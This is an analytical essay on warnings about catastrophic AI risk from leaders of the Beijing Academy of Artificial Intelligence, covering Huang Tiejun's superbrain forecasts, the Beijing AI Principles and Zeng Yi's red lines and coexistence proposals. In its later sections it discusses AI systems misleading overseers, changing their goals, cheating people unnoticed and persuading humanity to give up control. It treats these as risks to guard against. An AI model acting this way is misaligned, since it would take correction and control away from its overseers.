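# Public statements on catastrophic AI risk by leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

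## The academy, its leaders and the words they use

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese) is a non-profit, state-backed research institute that opened in Beijing in November 2018. It trains large AI models, publishes many of them for anyone to use, and hosts a yearly conference for researchers from China and abroad. Some of the people who have led it have warned in public that AI could escape human control, or even kill everyone. They gave these warnings in an essay, a research paper, open letters, a speech at a government forum and several interviews. Outside China, the warnings have had fewer readers than those of American and British scientists. They need careful reading because the speakers work for a body that local government set up, they changed posts over the years, and some of their key words have no exact English match.

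### An institute that the city set up

Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, dates the academy's founding to 14 November 2018, at a technology-transfer convention attended by the national science minister and Beijing's mayor. Beijing had already opened one institute for brain research and another for quantum information. The city government and Haidian, the district where the big universities are, direct and support all three institutes. The city's science and technology commission and Haidian District founded the academy with backing from the national science ministry, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The academy was meant to help carry out the Zhiyuan Action Plan, Beijing's plan for AI. In 2019, the Chinese news site Huanqiu listed Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi,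 ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan as members.

Chinese officials call a body of this kind a "new-type R&D institution". Guidance from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019), defines one as an independent legal entity with a mix of investors, market-style operation and flexible hiring. It can register as a company, a public institution or a "private non-enterprise unit", a legal form for non-profit services. BAAI took the non-profit form, according to LabIndex's *BAAI*, an entry in a third-party directory of AI laboratories. The ministry makes whoever runs such an institution responsible for it, but lets its sponsors close it and requires them to keep it from straying into other fields. A director of BAAI is therefore not a government spokesman, but he speaks under a sponsor that could close the institution.

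It is unclear how much the sponsors pay. LabIndex estimates the annual budget at 3 to 5 billion yuan (420 to 700 million dollars), but the range is so wide that it is probably best treated as a guess. The spending on people is clearer. Xinhua reported in *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) that BAAI undertook to support 100 scientists a year until 2021 and give each more than 500,000 yuan per year, which comes to at least 50 million yuan a year for each intake. Three years after BAAI was founded, Beijing Daily counted a research team of more than 260, including 94 part-time "BAAI scholars". The city now has ten new-type institutions, and their researchers get long-term and stable support, according to Beijing Municipal Government in *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026).

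The part-time scholars are one reason the academy is hard to classify. Huang Tiejun, its first director, headed a computer science department at Peking University when he took the job. He has described the academy's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", in an interview that Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) summarises, and he called the start-ups that come out of it a by-product. A university department seldom has the engineers to train a very large model, and a company wants a return on one. BAAI presents itself as a hub between universities and companies, focused on long-term research.

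Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, questioned in 2019 what the academy added. Huang had credited it with the world's largest dataset for object detection, but the paper describing the dataset came from the company Megvii, and its acknowledgements listed BAAI alongside two established funding schemes. Ding's self-described "cynical take" was that the exercise served to impress bureaucrats, though he exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety from his doubts. His doubts about its technical contribution are now dated, since the academy later built Wudao, one of China's first large language models.

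Readers can easily confuse BAAI with BIGAI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. BIGAI is a separate state-backed institute, founded in late 2020, whose sole mission is to develop human-level AI, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*. Remarks by its director, Zhu Songchun, are not evidence of the views of BAAI's leaders.

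### Who held which post, and when

A warning counts as a BAAI leader's only if the speaker held a post there at the time, or if the setting plainly identified the speaker by that post. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes an article on a machine "superbrain" that Huang published in 2015. The academy did not exist until three years later, so the article does not count. It is good evidence of what Huang thought before he took the job, but no evidence of what the institution thought.

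The title of the person who runs the academy, *yuanzhang*, appears in English as "dean", "director" and "president", which all refer to the same job. Huang held it until February 2024, when Wang Zhongyuan, a former executive of the video company Kuaishou, succeeded him (the month is from LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*). Wang spoke as head of the academy that June (Jiang, 2024, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*). Both men were at the academy's conference in June 2026. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng, 2026) identifies Wang as director, and BAAI's press release on Barchart (2026) identifies Huang as chairman of the board.

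Zhang Hongjiang helped to start Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, ran the software company Kingsoft, and then became BAAI's founding chairman, according to LabIndex's *Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江)*. He was still chairman in December 2021, when a Tsinghua institute welcomed him as a visiting professor, according to Tsinghua AIR's *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021). SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a page from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as "Chairman" of BAAI under his name, but the biography below calls him chairman of its Academic Advisory Committee. The committee title appears again in March 2024, in Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024).

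LabIndex still lists Zhang as chairman of the academy, but that entry may be out of date, and the pages that carry dates are more reliable. Zhang made his main public warnings in 2024, apparently as founder and senior adviser, and probably without much direct say over what the academy was building.

| Person | Connection with BAAI | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Hongjiang | Chairman | From the founding in 2018 (LabIndex); in post December 2021 (Tsinghua AIR) |
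| Zhang Hongjiang | Chair, Academic Advisory Committee | In post December 2023 (SCAI) and March 2024 (Tsinghua AIR) |
| Huang Tiejun | Director | November 2018 (Deng) to February 2024 (LabIndex) |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the board | In post June 2026 (Barchart) |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Director | From February 2024 (LabIndex); in post June 2026 (Zheng) |
| Zeng Yi | Work on the Beijing AI Principles | 2019 |
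| Tang Jie | Work on the Wudao models | About 2021 |

Neither Zeng nor Tang has been BAAI's chairman or director, so the date and setting of their statements need closer checking. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is separate from BAAI. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. What he says in those roles is not a BAAI statement. Statements by Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, raise the same problem with commercial roles. Jiang notes that several Wudao researchers went on to lead start-ups, and a founder who warns about AI speaks for a company with a commercial interest.

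### Extinction, control and machines that improve themselves

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. It is the most extreme form of catastrophic risk, which covers harm on a global scale. Headline writers often conflate the two. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, quotes a 2023 paper by Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". A marginalised humanity would still be alive but would have lost its say over what happens. Someone who puts their name to such a warning accepts that extinction is possible but does not claim that it is likely.

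Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks that humans do. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans at nearly all of them. The terms sometimes overlap. CSET defines AGI as software that "emulates or exceeds" human ability on most tasks, which also covers much of superintelligence. The difference matters for the argument because people can hope to supervise a machine about as clever as they are, but it is much less obvious how they would supervise one that is cleverer than all of them.

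Some BAAI texts also define AGI as requiring self-awareness. A very capable machine without self-awareness would not count as AGI under this definition, however much damage it might do, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive would also be a forecast about machine consciousness.

Self-improvement is an AI system's ability to make itself or its successors more capable without human help. In June 2026 BAAI released AREX, an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) which, according to Zheng, can survey literature, design experiments and help write papers. Such a tool speeds up research, but its work would count as self-improvement only if it built better AI without human help. The worry is that each improved system might then make improvements faster than the last, leaving people less and less time to notice and correct a fault.

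Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. It means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term and that writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so what counts as losing control depends on where the threshold for control is set. For example, a chatbot that ignores its instructions but can be switched off is out of control if control means that the system reliably does what its makers intend, but not if it only means that people can switch the system off.

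Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua who does not appear in the table above, used the term in something like the second sense in 2022. He said of neural networks, in Logogram's translation, that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". For years, senior Communist Party leaders have used a stock phrase about AI that can be translated equally faithfully as "ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or "ensure AI is secure, reliable and controllable". "Safe" suggests a machine that does not hurt people, while "secure" suggests one that hackers cannot break into and foreign powers cannot cut off. Sheehan translates the word as "safe/secure", though he judges from the context that the leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind.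 In other settings, *anquan* also covers the policing of politically sensitive content.

The same ambiguity has produced two English names for one meeting. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing, with Zhang Hongjiang and Bengio as co-chairs. Sheehan lists the meeting as one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, while Tsinghua AIR called it the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue". Tsinghua AIR also translated Zhiyuan as the "Institute of Wisdom", so an English reader could miss BAAI's part in the meeting. Logogram's English title for a 2021 paper on AGI that Huang co-wrote likewise includes "Security Risks", although much of the paper concerns machines that people cannot understand or control, which most English writers would call a safety problem.

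The surrounding text usually helps clarify what *anquan* means. A Party document of July 2024 called for oversight of AI *anquan* alongside food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public, but he could not tell which ones.

### What to ask of each statement

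How much weight a warning deserves depends on who the audience was, whether the text is a transcript or a summary, how the speaker says the harm would happen, and what action he asks for.

The audience matters because Chinese experts do not speak freely on everything. Logogram observes that prudent experts keep quiet when their beliefs conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent figures occasionally repeat a message on instruction. Where the leadership has not settled its position, experts have considerable freedom, and what they say is some indication of what they think. Logogram thinks it unlikely that the warnings are staged for foreigners, since most of the statements it collected are in Chinese, on domestic platforms, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences that were not publicised in English.

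That is a fair answer for a talk in Beijing, but it doesn't explain an interview in a foreign newspaper, where a BAAI leader may have other reasons to sound responsible. One may be partnership, since *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists the academy among the most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes. Another may be vanity. Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if they took up the subject late and have engaged with it little. Officials are also part of the audience. Chinese academics fill government advisory bodies and, by Sheehan's account, often have more influence on policy than their American peers.

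The exact wording of a statement matters, but it is not always preserved. BAAI's press release for the 2026 conference reports that the members of a panel "agreed" that self-evolving AI may become a catalyst for future advances. Wang Zhongyuan, who sat on the panel with four others, may have said this himself, simply nodded, or had reservations that the summary left out. Only a transcript could settle that, and most foreign readers would need a translation, in which the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security".

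Huang has said that the scary thing about AI is that it learns nearly everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do. This describes a capability but doesn't explain how it would cause harm. The 2021 paper goes further. In Sheehan's summary, it describes a system that improves itself until it far surpasses human cognition, with catastrophe as the default result unless people have taken sufficient countermeasures. This claim is specific enough to dispute. A critic can deny that the system would improve itself that far, or accept that it would and deny that the outcome would be bad.

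Requests for action also differ in whether anyone can check that they were met. In a 2023 paper, Yao, Hinton and Bengio asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which an accountant could check. A pause in training can also be checked, as can a red line (a capability or behaviour that developers agree never to allow) if it is defined well enough to test. Nobody can check in this way whether an appeal for more attention to risk has been met. When the people making a request run a laboratory, readers can also check whether it does what they ask of others.

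## Huang Tiejun's 2015 essay on a machine "superbrain"

In 2015, three years before BAAI opened, Huang Tiejun published an essay in Chinese on whether people could build a "superbrain", his term for a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He thought they could, and on the whole he looked forward to it. He researches visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence, according to *Tiejun Huang*, a page from his laboratory at Peking University. That may be why he started from the brain rather than from software.

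Logogram sets out the steps of the essay in English but quotes only a few phrases, so the wording below is mostly Logogram's. Much of the reasoning is in a survey that Huang co-wrote four years after the essay, when he was already running BAAI. *Brain-like Machine* (Huang, Yu and Liu, 2019) reviewed attempts to build computers on the same plan as a brain.

### From a copied brain to a superbrain

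Huang's argument starts from the claim that engineers can approximate the brain, either physically, with devices that behave like neurons, or virtually, with a simulation. His grounds appear in the 2019 survey, where he and his colleagues noted that a human brain has a huge but finite number of parts, about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. They saw no insurmountable technical obstacle to working out how these parts process signals, and they expected a detailed map of the human brain within 20 years. Much of the progress they could cite came from small animals. In January 2019, for example, *Science* reported that researchers had imaged a whole fruit-fly brain at nanometre scale in three days.

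Nobody understands how a brain produces intelligence, and Huang and his co-authors thought that understanding should come last. They wanted engineers to copy the brain's structure first, then train the copy until it showed the expected abilities. Their precedent was deep learning, which works well although nobody can fully explain why. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, count this approach among five theoretical routes to general AI, and say it rests on the assumption that what emerges from a reverse-engineered brain is intelligence. That is a large assumption, because a copy could leave out something essential, and its makers might only find out after they had built it.

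The virtual route was still far from its goal in 2019. SpiNNaker, a machine in Manchester with about a million processor cores, could in theory simulate between one and ten billion very simple neurons in real time, at most a tenth of a brain. In the survey, Huang and his co-authors also argued that no ordinary computer could ever do everything a brain does. Their example was that people can see that 1 and the endless binary fraction 0.111... are equal in the limit, while a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) cannot. If they were right, only a physical copy could match a brain. The example is weak because a computer program can check a proof that the two numbers are equal, but the case for a physical copy doesn't depend on it.

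Second, he argued that data for machine learning keeps accumulating. A copied brain would need this data because it would start out knowing nothing. The survey cites Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine that simulates a child's brain and then educate it. By 2023, Huang was pointing out that language models had more general knowledge than any individual person.

The third step in the argument was that devices outperform neurons. Researchers at Peking University had built an artificial retina that fires 40,000 times a second, while a primate's retina averages a few dozen at most, and it could read lettering on a fast-spinning blade. A German system, BrainScaleS, ran four million artificial neurons at 10,000 times the speed of living ones. A human brain has 25,000 times as many neurons, but if engineers could build a whole brain from such parts, it would be much faster than the original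 from the start.

Finally, Huang noted that machines can run without rest, cooperate at any scale and potentially improve themselves. These abilities extend the argument from a machine that matches the brain to one that surpasses it. A fast copy of one person is still limited to what that person could work out, but a million copies that share what they learn and redesign their own hardware might exceed that limit.

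Huang Tiejun concluded that there was no fundamental barrier to a superbrain. This is a fairly modest claim, and even the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI, accepted it. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) wrote that "carbon isn't magical" and that he could imagine no limit in principle, though he thought the hype had run far ahead of the technology. Guang-Bin Huang, Westover and colleagues (2024) go further in *Artificial Intelligence without Restriction Surpassing Human Intelligence with Probability One*, treating the outcome as certain if AI is not restricted. The later warnings are in large part about whether people will restrict it.

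### What a danger would need

The copied brain, the data and the faster devices are relevant only to whether a superbrain can exist, while tireless operation, cooperation and self-improvement are also relevant to whether people could control one. But a machine could have all of these abilities and still do as it was told. To show that a superbrain would be dangerous as well as possible, Huang would also have needed to argue that its aims might conflict with people's, that it could act on them in the world, and that people would fail to stop it.

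Huang doesn't seem to have argued in 2015 that a superbrain's aims would conflict with humanity's. If anything, he hoped it would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity. Nothing in his premises supports this hope, because speed, data and cooperation make a mind more effective without making it generous. His preferred method even counts against it, since engineers who copied a human brain closely enough to get its intelligence might well get its jealousy and fear too.

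Copying the brain before understanding it makes a superbrain easier to build, but it also leaves the builders unable to inspect the machine's goals before they switch it on. The 2019 survey is about engineering and does not discuss this problem. However, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang co-wrote, lists uninterpretable models as a source of risk.

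Huang admitted in 2015 that he might be too optimistic, and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He closed with a line from Turing, translated into Classical Chinese, that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there that needs to be done. As an ending, it reads more like encouragement to get on with the research than a call for caution. Zeng Yi drew the opposite lesson from similar uncertainty when he spoke to China Daily in February 2026. He said superintelligence might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and took this as a reason to put safety first.

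### The forecast of about 2045

Huang has given dates for several different milestones. In 2015 he reasoned from exponential trends that people would know by 2025 whether machines can surpass humans. He also expected AGI on analogue hardware (circuits that work with continuous signals, as neurons partly do) in about 2045. The 2019 survey forecast a machine close to the brain in structure and far beyond it in performance in about 20 years, or around 2039. In 2024 Huang said that in 20 years AI would perceive the world like humans, do anything they can, and be orders of magnitude faster.

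Logogram describes his forecast as hovering consistently around 2045, which is roughly accurate apart from the earlier date in the survey. The forecast was 30 years off in 2015 and 20 years off in 2024, so the date has hardly moved, whereas AI forecasts have a reputation for always being 20 years off. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had already made 2045 famous as the year when machine intelligence would overtake people.

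The 2019 survey presented building a machine with human-like self-awareness as a challenge for engineers, but the 2024 forecast covers only perception, function and speed.

A bigger difficulty is that in 2019 Huang derived his date from the expected progress of brain mapping and neuron-like chips. He and his co-authors dismissed neural networks run as software on ordinary computers as a stopgap that would be hard to scale up. They were wrong, since today's language models, including BAAI's own Wudao, are such networks, and developers have scaled them up enormously without a map of the brain. A date derived from neuroscience is therefore weak evidence of when language models will reach human level. Huang nevertheless kept almost the same date in 2024, and by 2026 he was claiming that AGI already partly exists.

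The 2025 prediction is hard to score. Huang said in 2023 that machines were already ahead of people in some narrow respects, such as the precision of their sensors. If that is enough to show that machines "can surpass" humans, the question was answered before the deadline, but it was still open at the end of 2025 if machines must surpass people at everything.

### Merger, guardianship and what is left for people

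In the 2015 essay, Huang hoped that the superbrain would let humanity transcend its physical limits and merge into an "even more magnificent" course of evolution.

Huang has since described the future differently. He has said that the "core mission" of AGI is to be the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. It would help people deal with climate change and "transcend the limitations of the human body", and it would expand into space while humans "watch over" the earth. This separation is hard to reconcile with a merger of humans and machines unless only some people merge.

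"Guardian" could also imply that people lose control of AGI, since a child's guardian makes decisions for the child and the child cannot dismiss him. With AGI in that role, people might be safe and well looked after but unable to overrule it. Huang may have meant something looser, such as a tool that protects people. He doesn't say in the remark who would decide if people and AGI disagreed.

His 2024 forecast led him to a gloomier thought. If machines will be able to do everything people can, and far faster, "what will be left for us to do?" In this future, people survive but are no longer needed. It resembles the "marginalization" that Yao, Hinton and Bengio's 2023 paper listed alongside extinction. Huang has elsewhere divided the risks of AI into sudden ones, which alarm everybody at once as the first atomic bomb did, and gradual ones that are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical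 fertiliser. People losing their usefulness one occupation at a time would presumably be a gradual risk, and nobody might ever feel obliged to raise the alarm.

### Does welcoming a successor count as a warning?

In 2015 Huang presented his forecast that machines will overtake humanity and absorb it mostly as good news, though many readers would find it alarming. His remark about angels and devils barely counts as a warning, because he mentions a bad outcome without saying how it might come about or what anyone should do to prevent it. The essay is better evidence that Huang took superhuman machines seriously, years before ChatGPT, than that he was afraid of them.

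One could reply that Huang's attitude doesn't matter, because if no humans remain, humanity is extinct whether or not anyone looked forward to it. Zeng Yi combined replacement and extinction when he told the UN Security Council about "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

But there is a good objection to treating replacement and extinction alike. Suppose an AI kills all eight billion people and then runs factories for a million years. Now suppose instead that people choose, over many generations, to replace failing parts of their bodies and brains with machinery, until no biological humans are left, though their memories, friendships and projects carry on. Neither future has any biological humans in it, but the second needn't involve killing anyone. Whether the second counts as the death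 of all humans depends on whether a person can survive having their brain replaced piece by piece, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

This helps Huang only if his merger is of the second kind, and the phrases quoted from the essay don't make clear whether it is. "Merging" could mean that living people continue in a new form, or that machines absorb human culture while humans die out or are pushed aside, in which case the people who died to make room for a superbrain would gain nothing from its magnificence.

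Machine successors might also not be conscious. In 2017 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Beijing that inorganic beings would gradually bring organic humans to an end. Wenhui Daily (2017) printed a reply by Yu Hai, who objected that this assumes the inorganic beings are conscious. Machines might learn what people like, he said, but without a heart they could not understand why people love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. This is a poor objection to Harari's prediction, because a machine doesn't need to be conscious to kill people, any more than a virus does. It is a much better objection to calling the result a continuation of human civilisation, since there would be no one to inherit it if the successors felt nothing.

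Huang's self-aware machine would meet Yu's objection if engineers could build it and know that they had succeeded, but knowing would be harder than building it. A close copy of a human brain would probably claim to be conscious whether it was or not, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. People would have to take the machine's word before handing it control, and they could not reverse that decision. So even someone who shares Huang's hopes has reason to want people to stay in control until such a test exists. Huang is not known to have asked for this in 2015.

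## The 2019 Beijing AI Principles and Zeng Yi's warnings

Six months after it opened, BAAI endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, a short code for AI research and use. The code covers AGI and superintelligence, so it is evidence of the institution's position on them, which Huang's essay is not. Zeng Yi, who works mainly for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. He has since given much stronger warnings than the code contains, but most came after his connection with BAAI had apparently ended.

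### Fifteen principles

BAAI released the code on 25 May 2019, according to the published English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). TechNode (2019) and New America's *Translation* both give 28 May, which is probably the date of a later posting, since Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) covered the launch on 26 May. Xinhua listed the joint issuers as BAAI, Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, but according to the English text, BAAI led the release and the others endorsed the code that day. A German data-protection journal reprinted the code in October under BAAI's name as *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

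Seven of the principles concern research and development, three concern use, and five concern governance. Many are typical of documents of this kind, such as that AI should do good, respect privacy and reduce bias, but two directly concern catastrophic risk.

Under "Control Risks", developers should keep improving "the maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems". The aim is to ensure "security" for data, "safety and security" for the system itself, and "safety" for its surroundings. The Chinese text probably uses *anquan* in all three places; if so, the translators rendered it differently each time. Controllability is one of four engineering qualities listed, and the principle applies as much to a warehouse robot as to a superintelligence.

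The last principle, "Long-term Planning", is the only one about machines far more capable than those of 2019. It states that "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence (people whose abilities are extended by technology such as brain implants), AGI and superintelligence "should be encouraged", and that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI continues to benefit people and the natural world. It does not assign either task to anyone. It is also listed under governance, so a laboratory could reasonably read it as someone else's responsibility. The Principles do not mention extinction or describe any way in which a superintelligence might do harm.

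The code's firmest instruction to developers, under "Be Responsible", is to "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid" the ethical, legal and social risks of their products. But each developer decides how large a risk is and how much action is enough. The code has no threshold of capability or danger, no body to check compliance, no penalties, and no duty to stop. The closest it comes to such a duty is a call for "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms" when something unexpected happens, which protects users' rights but does not address whether a company should have trained the model. Another principle encourages open platforms to prevent monopolies. A developer who follows it by publishing a powerful model cannot recall the model, and the code has no rule for when openness and control conflict.

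Some of this vagueness was normal. Google had published AI principles in June 2018, and the OECD published its own three days before BAAI. Zeng counted at least 76 such proposals worldwide by the end of October 2020 in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020). A capability threshold would also have been mostly guesswork in 2019. TechNode nevertheless judged the Beijing code a step in the right direction but not enough.

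Three weeks after the launch, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which included Zeng and Huang, issued national principles. The committee asked for research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI", which is close to Long-term Planning but less explicit about the kind of AI meant. Zeng told China Daily that the key to putting the principles into practice was more education for developers and the public, because many AI scientists have no training in judging the long-term effects of their work. Education does much less about developers who already know of a risk but are afraid of losing a race, a problem the Beijing drafters had recognised when they warned against a "malicious AI race".

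### Zeng's post at BAAI

In its report on the launch, Xinhua loosely called Zeng the "BAAI director", a post Huang held. Zeng ran a research centre inside the academy, whose name varies by source. Future of Life Institute's *Yi Zeng* has "AI Ethics and Safety". Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* has "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development" and credits him as founding director. Tsinghua University has "AI Ethics and Governance". These are probably all the same centre.

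Zeng still gave BAAI as an affiliation on slides dated 19 November 2020. By January 2023 the positions listed under his publications no longer included it, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) doesn't include it either. These omissions mean that he wasn't claiming to speak for the academy, though they don't prove that he had left.

Zeng's clearest warning under his BAAI title came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, asked what the pandemic could teach about other catastrophes. Zeng answered that nobody knew when AGI and superintelligence would arrive, but that every route to them could bring catastrophic risks. He called for "strategic design and long-term research" and a well-coordinated global team to reduce these risks. His answer is close to the Long-term Planning principle, with the word "catastrophic" added. He did not describe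 a catastrophe, so a critic would have had little to dispute.

### The June 2023 article

*Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023) was more specific. The Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, first ran the article on 4 June under another title. In it, Zeng defended two recent open letters. One, which he had signed, called for a pause in training large models, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are all hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill huge numbers of people.

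Zeng described two ways in which AI might threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might be so far above people that it viewed them as ants, and many believe it would compete with them for resources. Zeng spent little time on this and was more worried about current AI, which in his view processes information without understanding it. Such a system makes mistakes that people can't predict. It would not know what a human or death is, and people might not notice in time if one of its mistakes threatened human survival. AI could also exploit human weaknesses by stoking hostility and prejudice, and people could misuse it or build it into autonomous weapons. Because everything is networked, the damage could spread around the world.

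Zeng worries about machines that understand nothing, which is nearly the reverse of Huang's view that machines matter because they outdo people. It is harder to explain how machines like Zeng's could cause extinction. A faulty system running a power grid in winter could kill a great many people, but to kill everyone, a mistake would have to get past every operator and off switch in every country without any intelligence trying to make that happen. Extinction through human hostility is more plausible, since people already have nuclear weapons and might fire them on a false alarm. But in that case the AI contributes only the false alarm, and much of the remedy is to keep it away from the weapons.

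Zeng wrote that developers have an obligation to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, or at least to make the risk as small as possible, which is a heavier duty than any in the 2019 code. He also said they should build and release safety tools. He wanted users, governments, the media and the public to learn about the dangers, researchers to carry out "extreme and stress testing" on every way in which AI could threaten human existence, and all countries to join a Global AI Safety Committee. Outsiders could check whether a committee had met or a test had taken place. But Zeng did not say what should happen to a system that failed the test, so his proposals still gave developers no duty to stop.

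### Red lines as a backstop

*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues from 2024 or later, partly fills this gap. It divides an AI catastrophe into three stages: something triggers a fault, the AI fails and starts to do harm, and the harm escalates until it threatens human existence. A red line can remove triggers, help people react quickly to a failure, or slow the escalation.

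They proposed four red lines on this basis. An AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight. It must not help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, as when one person takes control of every self-driving car. It must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as a power grid, unless a human operator authorises the change. It must not do independent research on technologies that don't benefit humanity.

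Zeng and colleagues thought their list had a firmer basis than the five red lines from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, which they called "somewhat ad hoc". They conceded that their own terms still needed work, including "critical decisions", meaning those that people must keep control over. Their fourth line probably needs the most work, because taken literally it would stop an AI from working alone on a mathematical theorem with no known use.

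The paper contrasts preventive thinking, which starts from distrust of advanced AI and sets limits on it, with constructive thinking, which starts from trust and aims at harmony. It treats the two as complementary, with red lines as a fail-safe in case a machine's own ethics break down. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated talk that cites the paper, Zeng seems to have ranked them. A slide headed "From Risk Prevention to Optimizing Symbiosis" carries the labels "Passive" and "Active", apparently for preventive and constructive thinking respectively.

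The criticism follows from his 2023 article. If AI is dangerous because it doesn't know what death is, a rule against killing doesn't change that, and the AI may break the rule in a way nobody foresaw. Zeng still wanted to keep red lines. Another slide in the talk reads "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control", and he placed red lines for humans next to those for AI.

### Coexistence and the control it needs

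Zeng was interested in coexistence well before he wrote about red lines. The Beijing AI Principles already contain the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis", which appears again in his 2020 slides. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) turned the idea into 22 principles. It uses AGI in an unusual sense, in which both AGI and superintelligence "have life" and any less advanced AI is a lifeless tool.

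These living machines would owe people safety, empathy and compliance with the law. In return, people would have a duty to respect the machines' privacy and not to threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups unless these pose "an extreme existential risk to human existence". This exception only helps while people can still act on it, and they probably could no longer shut down a superintelligence that had become an extreme risk to humanity.

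Zeng, Zhao and colleagues give the fullest version of the proposal in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, so they want people and machines to work out shared values together, which would require people to change too. They would treat today's AI rather like a child. It would first acquire a sense of self, including an awareness of the harm it can do. Then it would learn to infer what others think and want (theory of mind) and to feel for them, and a moral sense would grow from there.

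All of this requires human control. Someone has to decide what the machine learns, test whether its empathy is real, and correct it if it isn't, which is impossible if the machine successfully resists. Red lines are meant to keep people able to do these things, so Zeng would undermine coexistence if he gave up red lines for its sake.

Zeng and colleagues largely accept this. In their scheme, outside supervision still provides "inviolable red lines", and people still make the ultimate decisions. They respond that developers should instil empathy now, while "AI remains controllable", so that it is already in place when the machines become too capable to supervise. They also admit that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony with a superintelligence.

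This is a good reply to the charge that Zeng would give up control too soon, but it is less convincing on whether the empathy would last. The long-term risks listed in his own slides include AI that evolves to change its goals or to cheat people without their noticing. An AI that can change its goals could also lose the empathy it learned early on.

Theory of mind causes a further problem, because a machine that understands people well can also deceive them, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Zeng's first red line forbids an AI from even having the ability to mislead its overseers. Taken literally, this would rule out the empathetic machine he wants to build. A weaker red line could forbid deception but allow the ability to deceive. People would then need a way to tell a kind machine from one that was pretending to be kind, and nobody has shown that any method would work on a superintelligence.

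The hope that empathy will protect the weak rests partly on biology. Zeng and his colleagues trace morality to mammals' care for their young, which gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. But they also quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People have plenty of empathy, yet gorillas are endangered. Zeng and his colleagues answer that gorillas have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas people have a chance to shape a superintelligence. That is true, but this chance again depends on people being in control at the start.

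Asking people to change their values is also risky. If a superintelligence persuaded everyone that they no longer needed a say in their own future, people and machines would agree perfectly, but people would have lost control. Leaving the ultimate decision to humans would not prevent this, because the people deciding would already have changed their minds.

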